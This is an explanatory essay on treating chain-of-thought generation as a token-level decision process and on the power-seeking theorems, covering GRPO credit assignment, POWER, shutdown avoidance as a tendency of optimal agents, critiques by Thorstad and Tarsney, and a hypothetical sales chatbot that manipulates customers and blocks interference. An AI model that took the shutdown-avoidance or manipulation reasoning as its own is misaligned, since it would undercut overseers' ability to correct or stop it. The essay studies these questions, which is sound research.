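# Chain-of-thought generation as a token-level decision process, and what keeping options open means in it

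## How is a chain of thought modelled as a series of decisions?

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between receiving a question and giving its answer. It can include intermediate sums, false starts and checks. The model writes it one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary. At each step, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, and a sampling procedure draws one and adds it to the text that the next step depends on. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason this way. A program checks the final answer, and training makes outputs that passed the check more probable.

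Reinforcement learning is based on the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice made up of states, actions, transitions between states, and rewards. Describing a chain of thought as an MDP means treating every token as a choice. This description also matters outside training, because researchers have proved theorems about power-seeking in MDPs. Some of these theorems rank states by POWER, a measure of how well a state serves many different goals. A chain of thought is a rather unusual MDP, and whether the theorems apply to a model partway through its reasoning depends on the properties of that MDP.

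### States, actions and reward

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the usual definition. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus every token written so far. The action is the next token. The transition appends that token to the prefix, which *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) writes as concatenation. The policy, meaning the rule that gives each possible next token a probability, is the language model. An episode runs from the prompt to the end of the output, when the model emits a stop token or the text reaches a maximum length.

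The reward is sparse. In *CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025), a response to a problem with a checkable answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. This is an outcome reward, which means that no token along the way has a reward of its own. An MDP also has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. Nearly all training frameworks for language models set it to 1, so a correct answer is worth the same however many tokens it takes. With a discount factor of 0.999, a correct answer would be worth about 0.95 after 50 tokens and less than 0.01 after 5,000.

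*Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a prefix as the expected final reward if the model continues from that prefix under its current policy. If the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, this value is the probability that the model answers correctly.

As Yang and colleagues point out, all the randomness in this MDP lies in the policy. In textbook MDPs, the result of an action is often random too. For example, a robot that tries to step left may slip, and a card player does not control which card comes next. Here, adding the same token to the same prefix always gives the same next state.

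The other feature is the reset. When the episode ends the text is gone, and the next episode starts from its own prompt. An agent that acquires money on Monday still has it on Tuesday; whatever advantage a prefix confers lasts until the final token and no longer. Training does change the model's weights between episodes, but the weights make up the policy and are no part of the state. (A conversation with several turns may look like an exception. There the earlier turns sit in the prompt, so one can count the whole conversation as a single long episode.)

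### Why the states form a tree

Tokens cannot be deleted. If a model writes that its last step was wrong and starts again, the new state contains both the mistake and the retraction. Two different histories therefore never lead to the same state, whereas several routes on a street map can lead to the same corner. Removing the last token of any prefix gives the only state that could have come before it, and the removed token is the only action that could have led from that state to the prefix. Repeating this back to the prompt recovers the whole history.

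Shah, Anandanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Learning in Tree MDPs by Treating Policies as Bandit Arms*, study MDPs of this shape, in which exactly one sequence of states and actions leads from the start to each state. Their examples are games such as Kuhn poker against an opponent with a fixed strategy, where chance affects which state comes next. The token-level MDP for each prompt is also a tree, but its transitions involve no chance. The tree is enormous, since a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, allows some 16 billion two-token continuations.

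A state here is a string of tokens, so two strings with the same meaning are different states. "So x is 4" and "hence x equals 4" lead to separate branches that never rejoin, even if the text that follows is identical.

In some systems, different paths can merge, so the states no longer form a tree. Yang and colleagues describe designs that cut the context down to a fixed window, periodically replace the history with a summary, or erase intermediate thoughts once they are no longer needed. Two different histories can then leave the same text. Conclusions that depend on the tree structure hold for the standard formulation, which is still the most common, but would need a separate argument for these systems.

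A toy model with two tokens, a and b, is small enough that we can list every state. Every output has exactly three tokens, so no stop token is needed. There are eight possible outputs, from aaa to bbb, and fifteen states: the empty start, two one-token prefixes, four two-token prefixes, and the eight finished outputs. A checker accepts aab, bba and bbb and rejects the other five. For each unfinished prefix, the table gives the best reward still attainable and the expected reward of a policy that picks each token by tossing a fair coin.

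| Prefix | Strings still reachable | Best attainable reward | Expected reward with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 8 | 1 | 3/8 |
| a | 4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| b | 4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| aa | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| ab | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| bb | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A perfect writer does equally well opening with a or b, because it can still reach a correct string from either. A writer who picks tokens by coin toss is twice as likely to reach one after b as after a.

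### The whole output as one action

A much simpler model of the same process is what Liu and colleagues call the response-level MDP, in which the state is the prompt, the action is the entire response, and the episode ends after one step. The usual reason for using it, given in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), is that the reward arrives only when the response is complete, which often makes it more appropriate to treat the response as a single decision. This kind of problem is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machine. A chooser sees some information (here the prompt), pulls one of many arms (here complete responses, of which the toy model has eight), and collects the reward.

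How much is lost by this simplification? If the question is what the best policy can earn, nothing is, and the proof is short. Write R(y) for the reward of a finished string y and π for a token-by-token policy. The probability that the policy writes y is the product of its token probabilities:

π(y) = π(y₁) × π(y₂ | y₁) × π(y₃ | y₁y₂)

The reward comes only at the end and the transitions are deterministic, so the policy's expected reward is the sum of π(y) × R(y) over all eight strings. This sum is a weighted average of the eight rewards, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A token-by-token policy can always reach that largest reward by putting probability 1 on each token of the best string in turn. The highest expected reward of any token-by-token policy therefore equals the reward of the best string.

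The two views have the same maximum, and they also permit exactly the same random behaviour, because any probability distribution over the eight strings splits into conditional probabilities for the first, second and third tokens. The token-level view adds redundancy. The toy model has a choice between two tokens at each of seven prefixes, which gives 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies but only eight strings. Sixteen policies produce each string, and they differ only in what they would have done at prefixes they never visit. In the games of Shah and colleagues, a fixed policy can end in several places depending on the cards, and its value is a sum over all of them. The toy model has no such chance events, so each deterministic policy ends in a single string and the sum has one term.

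This argument depends on the transitions being deterministic. Suppose that, in the toy model, the environment tosses a coin after the first token and inserts h or t into the text, and the reward is 1 if the last token is a after h or b after t. A string fixed in advance earns the reward half the time, whereas a policy that reads the inserted letter and then picks the matching last token earns it every time. Control theorists call the first approach open-loop control and the second closed-loop control. *Optimality and Suboptimality of MPPI Control in Stochastic and Deterministic Settings* (2025) defines the closed-loop problem as one where each control depends on all the disturbances so far, and the open-loop problem as one where the controls are chosen independently of them. *Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) points out that, under uncertainty, a list of decisions made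 in advance no longer determines a single sequence of states. Pure chain of thought has no such disturbances, but they do occur when a model calls a search engine in the middle of its reasoning, at least when it cannot predict the results.

The proof's other assumption is that the rewards of all eight strings are known. A model solving a hard problem can't look them up, because finding out which answer is right is most of the work. The equivalence limits what an ideal policy can gain from choosing in steps, but it does not show how a real model finds a good string.

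### Is it still reinforcement learning?

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, use the equivalence to criticise how the field describes its own methods. They single out two structural assumptions. The first is that a state is only the sequence of actions so far. The second is that the reward comes at the end and training spreads it evenly over all the tokens. They argue that together these assumptions reduce the MDP to a degenerate case, a contextual bandit, because generating tokens only assembles an arm and there is no environment to navigate.

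Their main case is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each question, GRPO samples a group of responses from the current model, scores them, and gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the toy model produces aaa, aab, bba and bbb. Three of the four pass the checker, so the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct string gets an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The update raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability far beyond its old value in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference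 model. If all the responses in a group are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the group gives no signal about which responses to favour.

An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each prefix. GRPO has no critic, so training takes less compute.

Samineni and colleagues simplify the GRPO objective by dropping the penalty, assuming that no token hits the clipping limit, and moving the advantage outside the sum over tokens because it is constant across them. With right-or-wrong rewards, the objective then has two parts, one that makes correct responses more likely and one that makes incorrect responses less likely. This closely resembles filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning, which repeatedly samples responses from the current model, sorts them with the checker, and trains on them as labelled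 examples. One remaining difference is that GRPO gives more weight to correct responses when the model mostly fails and to incorrect ones when it mostly succeeds, while the supervised version weights both equally.

The experiments support the claim of comparable performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B reached 92.1% with GRPO and 91.5% with the supervised method trained on both correct and incorrect responses, while DeepSeek-Math-7B reached 82.4% and 83.7%. The results are less close on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target. Qwen-2.5-1.5B scored 71.4% with GRPO, 65.9% with the supervised method, and 53.6% when the supervised method used only correct responses. "Comparable" is a generous description of the results for Llama-3.2-3B, which was trained on GSM8K and tested on the harder MATH-500, where it scored 34.0%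 with GRPO and 49.4% with the supervised method.

They also attribute longer incorrect responses to spreading credit evenly across tokens. The original form of GRPO divides a response's advantage by its length, so the update penalizes each token of a long wrong response less than each token of a short one. With an advantage of −1.73, the penalty per token is 0.017 for a wrong response of 100 tokens and 0.0017 for one of 1,000. In their Countdown runs, the average length of incorrect responses first fell and then rose substantially under GRPO and under the supervised method that used incorrect responses. It stayed about level when training used only correct responses. They conclude that longer outputs are poor evidence of learning to reason, which seems right for this task.

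The bandit argument is sound and restates the derivation above. The argument about supervised learning is weaker than the title suggests. In any MDP, the policy gradient (the basic update rule that Yang and colleagues set out) sums the gradients of the log-probabilities of the actions taken, each weighted by an estimate of how good the action was. This always looks like weighted supervised learning on the model's own behaviour. Equal weighting within a response is also justified, because with a discount factor of 1 and a single reward at the end, the return is the same from every token onwards. Dividing by length is a separate choice, which a training method can drop without changing the MDP.

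### What the token structure still does

Two problems can have the same best response and still differ in how a learner reaches it. The tree matters here because a model does not store a separate probability for each complete response. Responses that share a prefix also share the probabilities of its tokens, so changing the probability of a prefix changes the probability of every response that begins with it.

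Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, show that GRPO already assigns credit to individual steps, although its formula gives every token in a response the same advantage. In the earlier group aaa, aab, bba, bbb, the opening token a occurs in one wrong string, with advantage −1.73, and in one right string, with advantage +0.58. Both advantages act on the same probability, and their average is −0.58. Scoring the prefix a by the mean reward of the sampled strings that begin with it (0.5) and comparing that score with the group mean gives the same figure. Sullivan and Koller prove that this equality holds in general for a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the length of each response and makes one update per batch. Sampled responses that share a prefix thus provide an estimate of that prefix's value, so GRPO obtains step-level credit from a reward on outcomes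 alone.

The effect depends on responses sharing prefixes, and they checked for this while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Only twelve of 6,700 groups of six responses had no branching structure. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because a group counts as branching if just two of its responses agree for one token longer than the whole group does. The sharp growth in the shared portion of the responses as training converged is stronger evidence.

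In Sullivan and Koller's synthetic experiment, a small model, GPT-2, walked down a binary tree of depth four, one level deeper than the toy model's, by choosing "left" or "right". One path earned 1.0, every other path sharing its opening moves earned a negative reward, and all remaining paths earned 0.7. This is trivial as a bandit problem, with sixteen arms and one best. But when only the first move was shared and the bad paths earned −1.0, models trained with GRPO found the best path early on, yet produced it 0% of the time over the last 50 training steps. The penalties on the bad paths had also made the first move they shared with the best path less likely. When Sullivan and Koller divided each token's contribution by the number of sampled responses sharing that token, the figure rose to 75%, averaged over five runs.

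Rafailov and colleagues had noticed a similar tension in training on human preferences, where the reward applies to the whole response as a single bandit arm but optimisation proceeds token by token. They show that Direct Preference Optimization, originally derived entirely in the bandit setting, can also be derived in the token-level MDP, and that a model trained with it implicitly defines a reward for each token.

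Results from one prefix can also help estimate the value of another that is worded differently, but treating prefixes as unrelated arms rules this out. Chen and colleagues tested how well various methods estimate the value of a half-finished solution. They took about 5,000 intermediate states from roughly 1,000 mathematics problems and had the model complete each state 20 times to get a reference value. Giving every prefix the average reward of its group, as GRPO does, produced an average error of 0.164. PPO's critic, on data it had not seen, had an error of 0.161. A simple rule that pools responses containing the same intermediate numbers, regardless of the surrounding words, cut the error to 0.136. In training, that rule slightly raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score over a set of mathematics benchmarks, from 54.1% to 55.5%. On science questions, where such numbers are rare,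 the rule estimated values no better than the group average. Chen and colleagues therefore built a second method that pools prefixes by the similarity of the model's internal activations, and it improved on the baselines in every domain they tested.

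## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that certain things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is called the instrumental convergence thesis. The usual candidates include survival, resources and keeping one's options open. For example, an agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to win at chess can both use more computing power, and neither can continue if someone switches it off.

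Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalize part of this thesis in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They hold an MDP's states, actions and transitions fixed, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

### Options and POWER

A policy's visit distribution from state s records how much time it spends in each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γᵗ of a visit, where γ is the discount factor. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by its state's reward. The set of all visit distributions available from s, written F(s), formally represents the agent's options. Turner and colleagues call an option dominated if no reward function makes it the single best choice, and their theorems can ignore such options. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two states never does strictly better by alternating between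 them.

The value of a prefix in the previous section belonged to one reward function. POWER averages the best attainable value over many reward functions, on the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V*(s, γ) is the value of the best policy from s under reward function R, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer influence. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into a weighted average of future rewards, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

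Suppose the reward of each state is an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. At a dead end with reward r, the agent stays forever and its future reward is γr + γ²r + …, which equals γr / (1 − γ). POWER multiplies this by (1 − γ) / γ, which leaves r, so the POWER of a dead end is the average of r, or 1/2. If the agent can instead either stay forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there, the best policy spends every future step in whichever state has the larger reward. The starting state's POWER is then the average of the larger of two uniform draws, or 2/3. With n states where the agent can stay forever, each at most one step away, it would be n / (n + 1), so each further option adds less than the one before.

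POWER also depends on how long the agent can keep an outcome. If the agent can visit the neighbour but must return on the next step, it collects the neighbour's reward only every other step. POWER is then (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), which falls to about 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

POWER also counts options that an agent has no practical way of finding. Turner and colleagues note that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a variant that replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows. In their example, five dead ends lie two steps away, and reaching either of two hidden ones requires picking a single action from an astronomical number. With uniformly distributed rewards, the starting state's POWER is 1/2 for an agent that acts at random, 3/4 for one that can reach all but the two hidden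 dead ends, and 5/6 for one that can reach all five.

### Counting reward functions

The ranking of states by POWER depends on the chosen distribution. For example, if the only reward in the environment is at a dead end, no other state has more POWER than that dead end. To get a ranking that does not depend on one distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations, which assign the same rewards to the states in a different order. The set of all permutations of a reward function is called its orbit.

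*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with a simplified game of Pac-Man that can end in three ways. A ghost kills Pac-Man at once, or he survives and finishes with a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways, so the orbit has six members.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
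|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Survival is better in four cases out of six, and any three different numbers would give the same count.

Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote. Let f₁ and f₂ be two quantities that depend on the reward function, such as the POWER of two states. They write f₁ ≥most f₂ if, in every orbit, at least as many members make f₁ larger than f₂ as make it smaller. (Strictly, the members are distributions over reward functions, but a single reward function is a special case.) Members that make the two equal count for neither side, so an orbit meets the condition when the two counts are tied, even if both are zero. Each member counts once, however likely anyone is to build an agent with that reward function.

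The theorems assume that the environment is structured so that one set of options contains a copy of the other. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping some pairs of states turns every option in F(s′) into an option in F(s). In the Pac-Man example, swapping death with the cherry turns {death} into {cherry}, which is part of {cherry, apple}. No swap fits {cherry, apple} into {death}.

Proposition 6.6 applies this to states. If F(s) contains a copy of the non-dominated options in F(s′), then for every γ from 0 to 1:

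POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ)

The proof applies the swap to each orbit member that gives s′ more POWER than s. The result is another member of the same orbit that gives s more POWER than s′. Different members produce different results, so in every orbit at least as many members give s more POWER as give s′ more. If s also has a non-dominated option outside the copy, then for γ strictly between 0 and 1 the reverse relation fails, so in at least one orbit the members that give s more POWER outnumber those that give s′ more.

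Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. Suppose the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action a′. If the agent cannot return to its current state after a′, then a leads to at least as much expected POWER as a′ for most reward functions. A second conclusion needs a different condition, that the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of those two actions, or an equivalent one, straight away. Then:

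P(a is optimal) ≥most P(a′ is optimal)

This is the precise sense in which keeping options open "tends to be optimal".

Having more outcomes is not enough to meet the premise. Suppose one action leads directly to a dead end x, while another leads to a corridor from which the agent can choose between dead ends y and z. The second action offers more outcomes, but the agent reaches them a step later, after passing through the corridor. No relabelling of states turns "x from the first step onwards" into "the corridor, then y", so Proposition 6.9 does not apply. Nor should it, because when γ is very small, almost all that matters is the next step's reward, and the corridor is no more likely than x to have the higher reward.

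Theorem 6.13 covers such cases when γ = 1. The agent then maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so a finite detour costs nothing. What counts is the share of time it spends in each state in the long run, which Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution, or RSD. Let D and D′ be two sets of RSDs available from s. If D contains a copy of D′, and neither set overlaps in its states with the remaining non-dominated RSDs, then:

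P(D is average-optimal) ≥most P(D′ is average-optimal)

In the corridor example {y, z} contains a copy of {x}, so most reward functions now favour the longer route.

Corollary 6.14 is the special case behind the claims about shutdown. Pick any one state x in which the agent could stay forever, and suppose there is at least one other such state. Then:

P(an RSD other than x is average-optimal) ≥most P(x is average-optimal)

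With a third such state, the reverse relation fails. Average-optimal policies therefore tend not to end up in any particular state of this kind. They may still pass through it, as a robot may cross the centre of a room without staying there. An agent that enters a terminal state, however, can never leave.

In the full game of Pac-Man, "game over" is a terminal state. Turner and colleagues consider a position where a ghost immediately kills Pac-Man if he goes left, while other directions lead to thousands of possible RSDs. By the corollary, average-optimal policies tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the game's usual score. The same reasoning applies to any MDP that represents shutdown as a terminal state and has other places where the agent can end up. Turner and colleagues also suggest, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate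 resources to the detriment of other agents.

Optimal policies do not seek POWER by definition, and Turner and colleagues give a counterexample. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east to one with POWER 2/3. Yet going north is optimal with probability 1/3 and going north-east with probability 2/3. The northern state gives access to everything the other state does and more, but for most reward functions it is a detour.

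### Choosers that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so theorems about optimal policies may seem beside the point. Turner and Tadepalli show that the pairing argument works without optimality. Suppose a decision procedure takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that it picks an outcome in set A. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if there is a permutation φ that reverses every preference for A:

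if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ)

It follows that f(B | θ) ≥most f(A | θ). The procedure need not choose well for this to hold. In the Pac-Man example, a chooser that ignores its parameter and picks one of the three endings at random is retargetable from death to survival, because it is more likely to pick survival than death under every parameter, whereas a chooser that always picks death is not retargetable in this way. Picking a random ending differs from making random moves. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to randomly turning the steering wheel.

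They also strengthen the bound. If n permutations each redirect the procedure from A to B, and no two of them ever produce the same parameter, then every orbit contains at least n times as many members that favour B as members that favour A. The Pac-Man table is a case with n = 2. The original theorems guaranteed only that at least as many members favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. The new bound guarantees that, among members that favour one set over the other, at least n / (n + 1) favour B.

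Which actions are favoured depends largely on whether rewards are attached to actions or to later outcomes. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts on a platform with five possible actions, one of which is climbing down a ladder. If the rewards are attached to the actions, an agent that picks the best-rewarded action favours the other four over the ladder by at least four to one. If the rewards were attached to later outcomes instead, and every action except the ladder led to death, most reward functions would favour the ladder, because the player could reach every outcome other than death only by climbing down it.

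For learning algorithms, retargetability also depends on how well they explore. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never trains a policy that leaves the game's first room, so changing the rewards cannot redirect it to another room. Turner and Tadepalli imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, with a key in the first room and a sword outside it. If the key earns more reward than the sword, the trained agent stays in the first room, but if the two rewards are swapped, it leaves to get the sword. They speculate that better algorithms will generally be easier to redirect and will therefore show stronger tendencies of this kind. Redirecting trained agents this way also requires that different rewards instil different goals, and Turner has since argued that a trained policy need not have the reward as its goal.

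Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, add training to the model. They define the training-compatible goal set as the set of goals consistent with the rewards the agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns a goal from this set. They prove that in a new situation where the agent can either shut down or avoid shutdown, it is likely to avoid shutdown. This is because training rewards don't constrain the rewards for states the agent never encountered, so those rewards can be swapped without contradicting the training record, and the counting argument applies again to the goals that remain.

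This answers the complaint that the original theorems leave out training altogether. The proof still relies on simplifying assumptions, chiefly that training selects at random among the compatible goals. A real training process may be much more likely to extend a goal to new situations in some ways than in others. An agent that learned to accept shutdown in a hundred training environments might well accept it in the next, even though plenty of reward functions consistent with its training behaviour favour resisting.

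### Does counting permutations predict anything?

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that permutations are "motivationally inert". He imagines an agent that can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms, and that values shutdown at 3, each lasting state on the left at 2 and each lasting state on the right at 1. This agent will shut itself down. Exchanging the 3 for one of the 1s would make it go right, but it would then be a different agent. Counting permutations helps predict what an agent will do only if the agent could easily have ended up with the permuted values.

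For people this is often false. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, with still lower values, a crime has the highest value in three quarters of the permutations of these values, but his chance of committing one barely changes. He thinks the same may be true of capable AI systems that learn values from broad, reasonably well-chosen data.

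Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that some members of an orbit may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answered that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) offers a better defence by treating the symmetry as an expression of ignorance. If we know nothing that favours one outcome over another, we have no reason to think a utility function more probable than its permutations. He does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are random.

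On this reading, the theorems provide a starting estimate that should be revised with evidence about training. That seems the most defensible use of them, but it concedes much of Thorstad's point, because the count matters less the more we know about what training produces. Thorstad's optimism about training also needs evidence. Part of what he offers is that GPT-4o answered no when asked whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up cancer research, but a model's answer to such a question is weak evidence of how it will act.

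Tarsney also shows that little follows from ignorance of an agent's goals alone. He replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree in which the agent cares only about the final outcome, which is closer to generating a text with an outcome reward. His "random agent" maximises expected utility, with a utility function drawn from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and gives probability zero to complete indifference. He defines power as the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about. If one branch offers every lottery that another offers and more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If the larger set only contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, but not always strictly more likely.

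Many pairs of branches can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. On the first branch, the agent can rule out one outcome and get each of the other two with probability 1/2. On the second, it can raise one outcome to probability 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that likes two outcomes (utilities 1, 1, 0) gets an expected utility of 1 from the first branch and 4/5 from the second. An agent that likes only one (1, 0, 0) gets 1/2 from the first and 3/5 from the second. Which branch gives more power therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent likes, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of decision trees could predict the choices of random agents in general. He expects power to predict behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost total control, since being able to bring about nearly any outcome is useful for nearly any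 goal.

Thorstad also objects that the theorems establish the wrong conclusion. The argument for catastrophic risk needs agents that pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues' theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and POWER as they define it is compatible with wanting to help people or drink green tea. Thorstad is right about this, and Turner and colleagues say themselves that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Tarsney partly answers the objection by arguing that when agents want different things and will not defer to one another, power must be at least partly rivalrous, so that one agent's gain is another's loss. The objection does little to weaken the narrower claim that agents preserve options. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, reports a result by the philosopher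 J. Dmitri Gallow that preserving options is among the few values that remain convergent when we assume little about an agent's designers.

Thorstad's remaining objection concerns what counts as a separate outcome. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, each standing for something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options anywhere else, so the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either this would work, in which case the danger has an easy fix, or a sophisticated agent would regard all the states in Dreamland as much the same. Thorstad finds the second answer more plausible, and it undermines the counting argument, which depended on treating shutdown as one state among many.

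The probability that the best state lies in Dreamland depends heavily on whether its states' rewards are drawn independently. Suppose Dreamland has 100 states, there are three lasting states outside it, the agent can stay in any of the 103, and γ = 1. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, the probability is 100/103, or about 97%. It falls to 1/4 if all of Dreamland shares a single draw.

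The 2022 theorem can account for this distinction. It lets us restrict the reward functions under consideration and count only permutations that stay within the restriction. If we admit only reward functions that treat all Dreamland states alike, swapping one sheep-counting state with an outside state generally violates the restriction, so the extra states no longer add to the count. The objection doesn't invalidate the mathematics, but we need knowledge of the agent to determine which differences between states it will care about, and the count can change completely depending on which ones matter to it.

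## Do the theorems favour any token when every prefix is a separate state?

In the token-level MDP, every prefix is a separate state, so a reward function can give different rewards to any two strings, even if they mean the same thing. If all outputs also have the same length, the theorems favour no token over any other, which can be proved with a single swap.

### Swapping sibling branches

If two tokens, a and b, can both follow a prefix p, then every string that begins with pa has a twin that begins with pb and is otherwise identical. In the toy model, when p is empty, the twin of aab is bab. Let φ be the permutation that swaps each such string with its twin and leaves all other strings in place. Applying φ twice restores the original order, so φ is the kind of pairwise swap that Turner and colleagues use to define a copy.

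Suppose that under some reward function the best string after pa earns more than the best string after pb. Now give every string its twin's reward. The higher reward moves to the other branch, and b becomes the better token. The new reward function belongs to the same orbit as the old one, and no two reward functions turn into the same one. The swap also works in the other direction. In every orbit, therefore, exactly as many members make a strictly better as make b strictly better:

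P(a is optimal) ≥most P(b is optimal), and P(b is optimal) ≥most P(a is optimal)

The proof still works if unfinished prefixes have their own rewards, because φ can swap those too. It also works for any discount factor, because twins are always at the same depth. It applies to any two tokens in a vocabulary of 128,000.

The checker in the toy model accepts three of the eight strings. There are 56 ways to choose which three, and these make up the orbit. Opening with a is strictly better only if all three accepted strings begin with a, which happens in four cases. Opening with b is strictly better in another four. In the remaining 48, a correct string is reachable either way. If the eight strings all had different rewards, the orbit would have 40,320 members, and opening with a would be strictly better in half of them and opening with b in the other half.

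The premises of Proposition 6.9 hold in both directions here. The copy fills the whole branch, so no option is left over to break the tie.

A language model still gives some tokens far higher probabilities than others. The proof concerns the number of reward functions on each side, so it leaves these differences to be explained by what the model has learned or by the particular reward it was trained on. It rules out explaining them by one token leaving more strings reachable than another.

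### Every token closes options

If each finished string in the toy model has an independent reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected highest reward among n reachable strings is again n / (n + 1). Since n depends only on the prefix's length, so does this expected value.

| Tokens written | Strings still reachable | Expected best reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8/9 |
| 1 | 4 | 4/5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2/3 |
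| 3 | 1 | 1/2 |

These figures are also the POWER of each state when γ = 1 and the agent stays forever in the string it has finished. Writing a closes off four strings and writing b closes off the other four, so the agent loses four whichever token it chooses. Waiting doesn't avoid the loss either, because the length is fixed.

The figures are averages over reward functions for a prefix chosen in advance. A writer who knows the rewards can keep the best string reachable at every step and still earn 8/9 on average. The fall from 8/9 to 1/2 measures how much less the writer could achieve if someone changed the goal partway through.

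If the text were endless, every prefix would have a full copy of the whole tree below it. With rewards drawn independently from one distribution, every state would then have the same POWER. (This extends Turner and colleagues' definition, which covers only finite MDPs.) In a finite tree, only prefixes of the same length are sure to have equal POWER.

With a realistic vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the two cases look much alike until the very end. A prefix with one token left to write has a POWER of 128,000/128,001, and the finished string has 1/2. But this depends on good strings being common. If each string instead had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being correct, independently of the others, a prefix with three tokens left would almost certainly have a correct completion, while one with two tokens left would have only about a 1.6% chance of having one. Sibling prefixes would still have equal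 chances.

In chess, branches differ in size, and programs that score positions at random still play better when they search further ahead, apparently because a position with more legal moves offers more chances of a high score. In text generation, branches usually don't differ in size, because any token may follow any prefix. Differences can arise when a system forbids certain tokens at certain points, for example to force the output to be valid code. If sibling branches then contain different numbers of strings, the swap fails.

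### The chatbot salesperson

Alex Turner, the theorems' lead author, discussed models of this kind with a commenter called ofer, whose example was a sales chatbot. An episode is one exchange with a customer, and the state is all the text that either of them has written. If the state also includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, nothing the customer does can reduce the chatbot's options. From this ofer concluded that POWER is constant, and Turner agreed.

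They disagreed about what this meant. Turner saw no problem, because he thought there was no instrumental convergence in this model for POWER to detect, but ofer thought a sufficiently capable chatbot might still manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that this scenario belongs to a different MDP, whose states describe the world outside the chat. If people in that world can shut the agent down, the states no longer form a regular tree and POWER varies.

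The commenter then described such a world, in which each state gives the location of every atom on something like Earth and the agent's text appears by magic at every step. No computer inside the world runs the agent, so nobody can switch it off. If the physics is complicated enough, two different sequences of messages may never produce the same arrangement of atoms, in which case the states again form a regular tree.

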